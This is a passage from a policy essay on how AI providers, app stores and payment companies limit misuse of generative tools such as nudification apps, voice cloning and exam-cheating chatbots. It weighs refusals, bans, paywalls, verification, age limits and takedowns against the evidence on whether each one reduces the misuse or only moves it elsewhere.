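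In copyright law, *Cox* weakens a company's incentive to stay ignorant of misuse. If knowledge alone doesn't make the company liable, it can count misuse with little legal risk, even if it then does nothing about it. The law firm Haug Partners writes that the justices agreed there was no liability for "mere knowledge of infringement and insufficient action to combat it". The numbers could still hurt the company if its managers saw them and then tried to attract more of the same customers, because that would be evidence of intent, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against recording them.

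The EU ban gives providers a better, though imperfect, reason to check for misuse. Ignorance doesn't excuse a company from preventing foreseeable misuse, and it has to correct misuse that other people report. But the duty to correct covers "observed" misuse, so a company that never samples its requests has less to correct. Under Recital 12, safeguards "could include" ways of tracking and reporting misuse where the provider keeps control of the system, for instance by offering it through a website. This isn't a clear duty to measure misuse.

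A rule like Minnesota's gives a company the strongest incentive to count misuse, because the company is liable for the picture whether or not it knew, and counting can only help it find and fix the problem. But a company worried about liability will also refuse harmless requests from legitimate users.

The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose abusive users pay the photo-editing company €200,000 a year, and the company estimates a one-in-five chance of an EU fine. With a maximum fine of €140,000, the expected fine is at most €28,000, so the company would profit by ignoring the problem whether or not it counted the misuse. At the same odds, a company with a turnover of €1 billion would face a maximum fine of €70 million and an expected fine of up to €14 million. The fine alone won't persuade a small company to look for misuse, though it may still fear lawsuits or an order to take the editor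 off the market.

The Commission could give providers less reason to stay ignorant of misuse if its final guidelines treated regular sampling of usage as part of adequate safeguards whenever a provider runs the system on its own computers. Anthropic's Clio shows that sampling needn't be expensive or require staff to read anyone's requests. Checking images may cost more than checking text, but hardly enough to justify not doing it.

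## Measures short of withdrawal

EU law obliges a provider to correct the misuse it observes, but not always by removing the feature. The provider can refuse some requests, remove part of the feature, ban users, limit use, charge for access, check users' identities, block an age group or a country, or close the feature for a few hours. These measures stop different people, so knowing what share of use is misuse isn't enough to choose among them.

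### Refusals and narrower features

The mildest measure is a filter, which blocks plainly worded requests for misuse but misses some reworded ones and blocks some legitimate requests. Narrowing a feature removes some of its functions for all users, so it depends less on judging each request correctly.

In June 2025, Chinese AI companies restricted their chatbots in different ways to prevent cheating in the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) describes the differences. ByteDance's Doubao rejected exam questions but would still identify a landscape photograph. Alibaba's Tongyi disabled photo-based problem solving but still recognised other pictures. Moonshot's Kimi refused every image. Kimi's rule was the easiest to enforce because the software didn't have to recognise exam questions, but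 it also blocked harmless requests, such as help reading a photographed train timetable.

Providers can limit voice cloning, in which a model learns to imitate a voice from a recording, to the voices of people who have agreed to it. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found in March 2025 that four of six companies didn't take basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew (2025), and a fraudster can easily do that. A fifth company, Descript, made users record a consent statement, which is better, though Consumer Reports thought it easy to bypass. Requiring a recorded statement would also rule out some harmless projects, such as recreating a dead grandfather's voice for a family film.

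### Bans and rate limits

A ban removes a user, but only after the misuse has happened. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. The security company Pindrop found that someone had made the audio with ElevenLabs' technology. ElevenLabs traced the clip to its creator and suspended the account, a person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2024), but the calls had already gone out. Bans are most useful against people who would otherwise repeat the misuse. A mistaken ban harms an honest user much more than a mistaken refusal does.

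A *rate limit* caps how much one account can do in a given time. It stops bulk abuse, such as scraping or spam, but a person who wants a single fake nude never reaches the limit. Among honest users, it mostly affects the heaviest, such as a swimwear shop with a large catalogue. It also fails when new accounts are free, as happened with the image generator Midjourney.

Midjourney gave each new user a small free trial until 28 March 2023, when its founder, David Holz, suspended trials because of "extraordinary demand and trial abuse", as PetaPixel's *Midjourney Ends Free Trials After Fake AI Images go Viral* (2023) reported. In an email quoted by TechBriefly (2023), Holz attributed the decision to "massive amounts of people making throwaway accounts to get free images", at a time when the company was short of the chips that run its model. Some people had assumed that the abuse was the fake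 pictures of Donald Trump's arrest and of the Pope in a stylish coat, which had just spread widely. The misuse Holz described broke the provider's rules but did not harm the people depicted. Ending the trials solved the problem almost entirely, because those users wanted free images.

### Who stays after a paywall

A payment requirement is much less precise against users who want to do harm than against those who only want to avoid paying. ElevenLabs at first let anyone clone voices anonymously and for free. Users were soon sharing fake clips of celebrities, including one of the actress Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*, according to Fortune (2023). PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* reports that the company blamed "free anonymous accounts" and moved cloning to its paid plans. ElevenLabs admitted that payment "won't always prevent abuse" but said it makes users less anonymous. Its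 *An update on our preparation for elections* confirms that everyone who clones a voice must give contact and payment information.

The fake Biden call came about a year after the paywall. Its maker, a magician named Paul Carpenter, told NBC News, in a report preserved by the AI Incident Database, that the audio took less than 20 minutes to make and cost $1, and that he was paid $150 for it. A fee that ordinary customers would accept won't deter someone who expects to earn 150 times as much, though it's more likely to deter a teenager who wants to fake a film star's voice for fun.

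The effect on the misuse share depends on who leaves. Let a be the fraction of misuse that gets past a gate and b the fraction of legitimate use that does. The misuse share p then becomes

p′ = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

The gate multiplies the ratio of misuse to legitimate use by a/b. It lowers that ratio only if a is smaller than b, meaning that a larger share of legitimate use than of misuse gets through. The table shows two hypothetical gates for a photo editor with 1,000 requests a day.

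| Gate | Abusive requests left | Legitimate requests left | Misuse share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Small fee (a = 0.3, b = 0.1) | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| Check that honest users pass more easily (a = 0.05, b = 0.6) | 30 | 240 | 11% |

The fee prevents 420 abusive requests a day, which benefits the women in the pictures. But most people with ordinary edits go elsewhere, while determined abusers pay. If everyone pays by the request, the company now earns 82% of the editor's income from abuse. A provider that adds a paywall should therefore expect to need another measure soon.

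### Verified access to cyber capabilities

Professional verification is meant to be easier for honest users to pass than for abusers. It suits cybersecurity because identical requests can come from criminals and from *penetration testers*, whom organisations pay to find weaknesses by breaking into their systems. Refusing all such requests would leave defenders without help.

OpenAI started such a programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Under the current version, called Daybreak, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. Those who pass get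 fewer refusals. OpenAI rejects anyone whose identity check shows they are under 18.

Anthropic began in April with a small group of organisations, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans in August to expand verified access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers it introduced in October:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
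|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; reviewed with the US government |

Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier.

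A passport shows who the applicant is, which makes a later ban harder to evade. A business registration or a testing certificate shows what the applicant does for a living. None of these documents shows that the owner of a future target has agreed to an attack. For that, Anthropic relies partly on the word of in-house teams, which must promise that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The security keys make approved accounts, which are attractive to thieves, harder to steal.

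The programmes intrude on privacy. Anthropic may ask individuals for a government document and a live selfie, and it usually keeps records of their work. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) raises the same worry about American age checks. It counts 16 states whose laws explicitly require government-issued identification, and warns of surveillance, data breaches and adults avoiding lawful material because they don't want to identify themselves. The intrusion seems tolerable for security professionals, because they need verification only for the riskiest work and can use the ordinary models without it. It would be harder to defend in a photo editor, where people would have to show a passport to brighten a holiday picture, and a leaked list of who had asked for intimate edits would help blackmailers. A provider can reduce the problem by requiring the check only for the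 dangerous part of a feature.

In cybersecurity, the more serious objection is that access rules exclude legitimate users. Independent testers can't get Red Team access. A small firm without a recognised accreditation or similar public proof needs a registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work, which can exclude skilled testers who have just started a firm. Daybreak isn't available in every region, although criminals attack hospitals everywhere. Honest users can also lose access through the provider's mistakes. OpenAI apologised after a verification fault led it to remove access from some approved users, who had to reapply with no guarantee of success. Its support staff can't override a refusal or give details of the checks behind it.

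Despite these objections, the case for verification holds where the alternative is to refuse everybody. The objections are reasons to accept more than one kind of proof and to explain refusals. Anthropic does better on accepting different kinds of proof, since in-house teams can offer published research or a redacted test report instead of certificates. It also lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

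### Age limits and geoblocking

Unlike the other gates, an age limit usually protects the people it excludes. Character.AI lets users talk to more than ten million AI characters created by other users. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company announced in October 2025 that under-18s would lose "open-ended" chats by 25 November, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. About 10% of its 20 million users were affected, according to figures in SiliconANGLE (2025). Content filters will not be enough if the conversation itself does the harm. The company said regulators and others had asked how open-ended chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

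The company first limited teenagers to two hours a day, a transitional rate limit that lasted less than four weeks. The limit on open-ended chat has an obvious drawback. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companion chatbots, quotes users who supported protection from sexual material but objected to also losing a source of comfort and creativity. Some wanted alternatives and time to adjust.

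Character.AI's age check can flag adults and miss minors. According to PiunikaWeb, software estimates who is under 18, and adults it misclassifies must submit a selfie, then a government document if the selfie is inconclusive. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) calls the enforcement weak and says that people can easily sign up with a false age, though its evidence that young people still get in is anecdotal. Displaced teenagers can also use other services, which the law firm CMS says small developers quickly set up to attract them and which it describes as generally far less safe.

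Meta chose a narrower restriction. According to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*, the company stopped teenagers from using its AI characters until a revised version was ready. It kept its general assistant open to them, so they could still get help with tasks such as essays.

*Geoblocking* refuses users whose internet connection appears to come from a particular place. Users can usually avoid it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer in another country. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites with two VPN services to see whether visitors could avoid European age checks. One site blocked both services, two checked everyone's age regardless of location, and the other 151 did neither.

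Geoblocking is a reasonable way to obey laws that differ between countries, but a poor way to stop determined users, who can use VPNs. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that blocking VPNs as well leads towards a more closed internet, and points out that employees commonly use them to reach their employers' systems. Geoblocking also works poorly against image abuse because it depends on the user's location, not that of the person in the picture. A woman in a country with a strict law therefore gets no protection from a user in a country without one.

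### Closing a feature for the length of an exam

The gaokao, China's university entrance exam, is an unusually good case for a short suspension. About 13.4 million people took it in 2025, and for many it is the only route to university. Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* that the leading chatbots switched off photo recognition, or refused to answer photographed test questions, during exam hours from 7 to 10 June.

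On an ordinary day, a photograph of a maths problem is probably homework. During an exam, a photograph of that day's paper is almost certainly cheating, because candidates may not have phones and nobody outside the hall should have the paper. The timing raises the base rate of misuse so far that the provider can presume misuse without knowing anything about the user, which it normally can't do with a classifier.

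The presumption is weaker for the larger group of requests that the chatbots blocked. The chatbots had no copy of the secret paper to compare with, so they had to refuse anything that looked like an exam question. If 1,000 candidates smuggled in phones and photographed five exam questions each, while 200,000 other students each photographed one homework question, cheating would account for only 2.4% of the photographed questions.

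A suspension could still be justified at 2.4%, because honest users can wait until after the exam, when answers are worthless to cheats. Homework help is as useful in the evening as in the morning, so nearly all legitimate use counts as having a substitute when calculating the threshold for withdrawal. If honest users lose 5% of the benefit by waiting, a fifth of the cheating moves to other tools, and answering an exam question does ten times as much harm as answering a homework question does good, the threshold is about 0.6%. The biggest companies also acted together, which made it harder for cheats to switch to a rival's app.

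It is unclear whether the suspension prevented much cheating. *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025), a commentary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, argued that it was "less about plugging genuine loopholes". Exam halls already have phone bans and signal jammers, but the checks have failed before. In 2021 a candidate in Hubei province got a phone past security inside a thin piece of clothing and sent photos of questions 46 minutes into the exam, according to an education ministry notice reproduced in 21英语网's *手机进考场* (2021). The candidate got no answer from the homework app, and its maker said it had reported the case, as TechNode (2021) noted.

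The suspension mainly affected university students, who lost access to tools they used for coursework. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reports that one student complained of having to download ChatGPT again, which suggests that a well-equipped cheat could also have switched to another tool. The companies had made no official statements, so many people learned of the restriction only when they tried to use the tools. Before the June 2026 exam, the main platforms told state television that they would restrict exam-related features again but leave everyday questions open (Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026)). Announcing a suspension in advance is usually risky because abusers can prepare for it, but students in an exam hall have few ways to do so.

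### Matching the measure to the pattern

The company can decide which measure to try by examining the usage data to see how the misuse is distributed and what a reviewer needs to know to recognise it.

| Pattern | How the data shows it | Measure to try |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse concentrated in few accounts | A small number of accounts produce most of it | Bans, with payment or identity checks to slow their return; rate limits for bulk use |
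| Misuse visible in the request | Reviewers who see only the request agree about it | Refusals |
| Misuse visible only in context | Reviewers change their minds when told who is asking, about whom, or when | A check that supplies the missing fact |
| Misuse inseparable from the function | The same harm occurs when every filter works | A narrower feature, an age limit, suspension or withdrawal |

When misuse is visible only in context, a company can easily choose a check that establishes the wrong fact. Suppose a man uploads his former girlfriend's holiday photograph and asks for her bikini to be made smaller. The company could learn his name from a passport and his job from a photographer's licence, but neither would show whether she agreed to the edit. A live selfie from the person in the picture would be much better evidence that she did. Because requiring one would also inconvenience a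 retoucher working on clients' wedding photographs, the company should ask for it only when an edit would expose more of someone's body.

Most features show several patterns at once. Providers should start with the measures that burden honest users least, then measure the misuse that remains. Suppose the photo editor gets 6,000 abusive and 4,000 legitimate requests a month. Banning the worst accounts removes 3,000 of the abusive ones, and a filter stops 80% of the rest. That leaves 600 abusive requests, or about 13% of the total, ignoring the few honest ones that the filter blocks. If the company's threshold for withdrawal is 9%, it needs another measure to keep the editor. A selfie check that stopped half of the remaining abuse would bring the share down to about 7%.

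### Checking that a measure worked

Comparing misuse in the weeks before and after a new measure can be misleading, because misuse also rises and falls for other reasons. It is better to apply the measure to a random half of accounts first and compare the two halves. Suppose each half produced 3,000 abusive pictures a week before the provider installed a filter. A week later, the filtered half produces 300 and the other half 2,000, because a craze has passed. Output in the filtered half has fallen by 90%, but it is only 85% lower than in the unfiltered half, and 85% is the better estimate of the filter's effect. Abusers who notice the difference may open new accounts until one lands in the unfiltered half, so the provider should assign people by device or payment card where it can.

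When each abusive picture injures someone, leaving half the accounts unfiltered for a month would be hard to justify. The company could instead introduce the measure in stages a day or two apart, or compare two versions of it. The companies running the Chinese chatbots could compare the number of exam-like photographs uploaded during exam hours with the number from the same hours a week earlier. A large increase would suggest attempted cheating, while no increase would support the view that the suspension was unnecessary.

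The company should track the number of abusive outputs as well as their share of all outputs, because a fee can lower the number while raising the share. It should also count attempts. If abusive outputs fall but attempts don't, the filter is blocking people who still want the pictures, and the company should expect them to look for ways around it. Signs of this include new accounts that use a banned user's device or card, and a rise in similar requests to the company's other products.

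The company also needs to count the honest users its restrictions block or drive away. It can have people review a random sample of refusals and ask users who leave at a paywall what they wanted to do. Appeals alone will understate the damage. If Character.AI wrongly placed 1,000 adults in its teenage version and 300 proved their age, the company would see only 300 mistakes, because the other 700 might have left rather than send their passport to a stranger.

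Finally, someone outside the company should try to get past the measure, as Consumer Reports did with voice cloning, and should try again after a few weeks. These tests are needed because a company can detect in its logs only the kinds of evasion it knows how to recognise.

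## What happens after nudification apps and models are taken down

People can sometimes still use a tool after its maker withdraws it. The maker of the undressing program DeepNude withdrew it in June 2019, within days after it became widely known, because people were too likely to misuse it. It had gained more than 95,000 users, according to Ding and colleagues. DeepNude ran on users' own computers, so withdrawing it did not delete the copies they already had. Its code also circulated on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Six years later, Ding and Suresh listed DeepNude among the open models behind nearly 200 nudification programs. They don't say how many of those programs used DeepNude's code, so we know that the code survived but not how much abuse it went on to cause.

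The photo-editing company is in a better position because its editor runs on its own servers, so switching it off leaves no copies behind. Its users can still look for another tool, and how easily they find one depends on who makes, hosts and advertises such tools.

### The supply chain

Nudification tools usually start with a base model such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. Hobbyists adapt it with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that lets the model reproduce a particular face or style. Hosting sites store these files, and other people build apps and websites that need only a photograph and a click. Advertisements, search engines and forums bring in users.

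Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources to map this chain. They group its technologies into five roles: making the images, distributing them, helping people find images and tools, running the infrastructure, and taking payment. One supplier often serves many tools. They cite an audit of 85 nudification websites, which found that 62 used hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare and 53 let users sign in through Google. Such a supplier could disrupt dozens of sites at once. But the researchers knew of no study that had traced which models the apps run on, so it's hard to predict which apps would break if a host deleted a particular model.

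*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the largest count of adapted models. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the hosting site Civitai at the end of 2024, with about 14.9 million downloads. The study also examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and a newer model, Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face, and labelled 2,083 of them as deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women. Some creators said they needed only 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, a powerful home computer could produce results in 15 minutes.

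These numbers don't measure how many fake nudes people made, since a single download could lead to thousands of pictures or none. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1% had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work), though some uploaders probably hid their purpose because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. The data is better evidence of who supplied the models. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one celebrity model, so the other half supplied roughly 96% of the total.

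*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examines the people who share nudification tools, using the text of 282,154 comments from a recurring thread on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all from June to November 2025. The 4chan users mostly shared files and instructions for making images on their own computers, while Reddit users promoted commercial apps. Of the 1,543 Reddit users who mentioned such an app, 1,021 posted a referral link, which could earn them free credits if someone signed up or paid.

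Some 4chan users also taught beginners. Of the 71 named users who started posting their own images during the study, 40 had previously interacted with one of these teachers. Medeiros and colleagues therefore suggest disrupting the teaching as well as removing the images. That may be sensible, but the evidence is weaker without knowing how many of the users who never started posting images had also interacted with a teacher. More than 95% of the posts were anonymous, so the 71 named users may not be typical.

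### Removals from app stores

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project found 55 nudification apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Of these, 38 were in both stores, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store*, so there were 64 different apps in total. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that Google and Apple each removed more than two dozen apps after the group and CNBC contacted them.

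In April, the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) searched Apple's and Google's app stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress". It found 46 apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's, and about 40% of them could undress women in its tests, according to *TTP Report* (2026), a press release from its parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability. Android Authority (2026) reported that 18 of the Apple apps and 20 of the Google apps could do this. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

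The fall from 47 apps to 18 at Apple and from 55 to 20 at Google may reflect progress, but the counts are comparable only if the group searched for and tested apps in the same way both times. The revenue figures also suggest that the two lists included different apps. The January apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, and the April apps, though fewer, had earned more than $122 million. Either the April list included apps missing from January's, or the remaining apps had earned a great deal in three months.

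The download totals, 705 million in January and 483 million in April, don't measure misuse, partly because Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* also counted apps that could put a woman in a bikini, which some general photo editors can do. If the photo-editing company's app had 50 million downloads, all of them would count, including the swimwear shop's. Lifetime totals don't fall when people stop downloading an app, so the drop between January and April reflects a different list of apps. Weekly downloads would better measure whether the removals worked.

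The stores also made it easy to find a replacement for a removed app. When the group typed "AI NS" into Apple's store, the store suggested the search "image to video ai nsfw", and several of the first ten results were nudification apps. Both stores ran advertisements for such apps. A store could make the apps harder to find, including any its reviewers had missed, by blocking these suggestions and advertisements.

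### Models deleted from Civitai

Civitai banned models of real people in spring 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Users soon uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to a news report that Ding and colleagues cite. That is only about 15% of the number of celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai a few months earlier. Most of the models apparently did not reappear on Hugging Face, though they may have gone elsewhere.

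*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) covers 41 days of posts from 4chan's Adult Requests board in early 2026, along with the models that users had linked to. Of the 1,451 models described as sexual, 98.7% came from one archive, which the paper deliberately leaves unnamed. The original host had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them.

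The 63% figure isn't an estimate of how many deleted models survive, because the sample came from an archive that exists to preserve them and couldn't have included a model that had disappeared completely. To estimate that share, researchers would have to list a host's models before a purge and search for each one afterwards.

Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of tools on 4chan rose in July and August 2025, which they consider a possible sign of displacement from Civitai. But their data starts on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't compare the rise with the level before it. They also had only 22 days of data for June, which makes that month look quieter than it was. In July, one commenter was downloading a model of one actress or singer but couldn't find models of two others, and said that people had been making new ones privately since the ban. Determined users could replace what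 Civitai had deleted, but it took time and some skill.

Deleting celebrity models does much less for a woman who isn't famous. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on the board, and 55.8% of them showed people who weren't celebrities. They compare this with 4.7% in earlier research, but that research covered sites such as MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities, so the difference doesn't show how quickly the targets changed. More importantly, a user can now animate a single photograph with a general video model and doesn't need a LoRA of the person, so deleting every model of a named person wouldn't stop someone from doing this to a classmate. Wan, a general video model that anyone can download, produced about two thirds of the videos.

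### What followed the closure of MrDeepFakes

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) contains the most careful measurement of displacement. MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025, about a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to post NCII and requires platforms to remove it when a victim asks. The researchers treated the two events as one because they were so close together.

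They also studied 4chan and two pornography forums, which they call Website A and Website B. For each section with deepfakes, they combined other pornography sections of the same site into a *synthetic control*, a weighted average that had followed a similar path before the event. The control estimates how busy the deepfake section would have been without the event. The table shows the average weekly difference from that estimate over the 23 weeks after the event.

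| Section | Measure | Weekly difference |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 |

The researchers checked whether these differences could be due to chance by repeating the calculation for each ordinary section as though it had been the one affected. On Website A, the deepfake section diverged from its predicted path more sharply than any of the 26 others. The 4chan result is weaker because there were only nine boards to compare. Two other sections of Website B, for celebrities and for fakes, showed no significant change.

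Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved the activity instead of suppressing it. Their data is good evidence that deepfake posting on these sites did not fall. It's weaker evidence that the growth came from MrDeepFakes, because the growth is too large. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts over roughly seven years, or about 134 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. Website A also gained about 2,560 newly active contributors over the 23 weeks, but only 1,880 people had ever posted media on MrDeepFakes. Some of the 2,560 may have been counted twice, since anyone who returned after two months of silence counted as newly active. Even so, most of the growth must have had another source, unless MrDeepFakes was far busier in its last months than on average.

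The timing and subject matter also give reason to doubt that MrDeepFakes' users moved to Website A or 4chan. Website A's growth began in mid-March, several weeks before the closure. The researchers suggest that users may have been anticipating the new law or reacting to a British one. Better tools could also explain the growth, since the first widely used version of Wan came out that February and would have increased AI-generated pornography without affecting the ordinary sections used for comparison. On 4chan, most requests seemed to concern private individuals, such as wives, colleagues and classmates, so someone who missed MrDeepFakes' celebrity videos would have had little reason to go there.

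The study also counts only people who posted, not viewers. Ding and colleagues put MrDeepFakes' users at more than 650,000, so fewer than 0.3% had ever posted media. Nobody measured what the rest did. MrDeepFakes had been the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes, and according to its closing notice, it had lost its data. Even if every contributor had moved elsewhere, a woman depicted in fake videos on the site could have been better off, because strangers were less likely to come across them.

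### Whether removal moves abuse or reduces it

Replacements can appear quickly, which is some evidence for the view that removal only moves the abuse. MrDeepFakes itself started about a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018. When a nudification app vanished from Telegram in October 2025, a Reddit user asked whether there was a backup, and someone replied with a referral link to a competitor.

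In 2018, two large American sex-advertising sites shut down shortly after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that within months, both advertisements and customer visits had risen significantly on foreign sites outside the reach of American law. However, people who make a living from a service or already pay for it have a stronger reason to look for a new site than someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague on a whim.

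The evidence that added difficulty reduces abuse comes mostly from people who tried to get images and failed. In the 4chan thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image got a reply that supplied anything. Software labelled the posts and probably missed some successes, but even ten times as many successes would be only 3.5% of requests. Someone who loses an easy app and turns to that thread probably won't get an image unless they learn to make it themselves. Requests may succeed more often on the Adult Requests board, where some people advertised a menu of sexual scenes and took orders. The busiest of them produced 780 items in 41 days.

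Lost advertising seems to matter too. In October 2025, the app that Reddit users promoted most changed its terms so that it could cancel their reward credits. Mentions of it fell sharply, and most of those that remained were complaints about lost credits. Total abuse may not have fallen, because some users switched to promoting other apps and mentions don't measure use. But the case suggests that much of the promotion depended on rewards that a company or its payment processor could cut off.

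Both sides could be right about different people. Someone who already runs Wan on a home computer loses nothing when a website closes, and can still fill other people's requests. A teenager who needs a free, one-click tool may give up, especially if the app store and search engine no longer suggest another. A hosted image editor mostly serves people who want something easy, so if it were withdrawn, a smaller share of its users would probably move to other tools than the MrDeepFakes study suggests. How much smaller depends on how many easy tools remain, and there were still many in 2026.

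Lawsuits have closed some nudification sites. San Francisco's city attorney announced in June 2025 that the office had shut down ten of them, and Meta sued the company behind a network of nudification apps the same month. The number of closed sites is weak evidence of how much abuse stopped, because visitors may have moved to the remaining sites. The research company Graphika estimated that 34 nudification services had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. A count of visitors to these and any new services after the lawsuits would be much more useful.

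Researchers could tell the two explanations apart with measurements like these:

| What to measure | If abuse only moved | If removal reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| New users of the remaining tools | Rise by about as many as the closed tool lost | Rise by fewer |
| Fake images made across all tools | About the same | Fewer |
| Views of those images | About the same | Fewer |
| Victims found in repeated surveys | About as many | Fewer |

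The first row would give a provider an estimate of d, the part of misuse that is displaced, in the withdrawal formula. It requires knowing how much the closed tool was used, which the MrDeepFakes study lacked. All four measurements also need a comparison group, because better tools could raise total abuse even if a removal worked. If abuse would have doubled in a year but rose by only half, the removal prevented a quarter of the abuse that would otherwise have occurred.

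The app stores could provide such a comparison. In April 2026 Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven, and iPhone users can't install apps from Google's store. If an app disappeared from Apple's store but stayed in Google's, and downloads of similar apps then rose among iPhone users but not Android users, the difference would suggest how many people had switched. The Tech Transparency Project already gets lifetime download totals from an analytics company, and weekly figures from before and after each removal would be enough for this test. Researchers would also need to check traffic to nudification websites, since people who can't find another app can use a website instead.

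## How payment companies decide whom to cut off

Nudification apps that charge money depend on payment companies, which never see the images the apps produce. These companies already use the process an AI provider would need when deciding what to do about a capability that is mostly misused. They measure a ratio, compare it with a published limit, and act on the result. They also cut off businesses without using any numerical measure.

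### From the card to the merchant

When a customer pays the photo-editing company by card, several firms handle the payment. The *issuing bank* gave the customer the card. The *card network*, usually Visa or Mastercard, connects the banks and writes the rules. The *acquiring bank*, or acquirer, collects the money for the merchant. Many merchants deal only with a *processor*, such as Stripe or PayPal, which connects them to an acquirer.

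Any of these firms can stop the payments. An issuing bank can decline them, a processor can close the merchant's account, and an acquirer can drop the merchant or the processor. A network usually has no contract with the merchant, so it penalises the acquirer, which then puts pressure on the processor or merchant.

A merchant that loses its account may struggle to get another. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires an acquirer that drops a merchant for certain reasons, including excessive fraud or illegal sales, to add that merchant to a shared list within five days. The entry stays there for five years. Other acquirers must check the list before they sign a merchant, but they may still accept one that is listed.

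### The numerical limits

A *chargeback* is a card payment that the cardholder's bank reverses, typically because the cardholder disputes it. Visa and Mastercard limit how often this happens to a merchant. Nacha, which sets the rules for American bank-to-bank payments, similarly limits debits that customers' banks return as unauthorised.

| Programme | What it counts | Limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
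| Visa | Fraud reports plus disputes, as a share of the month's remote payments | 1.5%, with at least 1,500 cases | $8 a case |
| Mastercard, lower tier | Chargebacks, as a share of the previous month's payments | 1.5%, with at least 100 chargebacks | Nothing in month 1, rising to $100,000 a month |
| Mastercard, higher tier | The same | 3%, with at least 300 chargebacks | Nothing in month 1, rising to $200,000 a month |
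| Nacha | Unauthorised returns, as a share of debits over two months | 0.5% | Up to $100,000 a month if the merchant's bank doesn't fix the problem |

The Visa limit comes from a Visa fact sheet (2025). It has applied in the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region since April 2026, when it fell from 2.2%. The Mastercard tiers come from JPMorgan Chase's *Mastercard Excessive Chargeback Merchant (ECM) Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022).

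Suppose the photo-editing company takes 80,000 Visa payments in a month. Banks report 1,000 of them as fraud. Customers formally dispute 600 of those, plus 200 others for reasons such as a subscription they thought they had cancelled. Visa counts the 600 twice, as fraud reports and as disputes, so the company has 1,800 cases and a ratio of 2.25%. If Visa counted each payment once, the company would have 1,200 cases, too few for the limit to apply. According to Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, Visa allows a grace period for a first breach in 12 months. After that, another such month would cost $14,400.

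The company also takes 10,000 Mastercard payments a month and gets 200 chargebacks, or 2%. In the lower tier, there would be no penalty in the first month, but penalties would total $17,000 over the first six months and $192,000 over the first year. Mastercard charges the acquirer, which would probably pass the cost on to the company. To end the penalties, the company must stay under the limit for three months in a row, which at this volume means no more than 149 chargebacks a month. If it stays under for only two months, the count of months over the limit resumes where it stopped.

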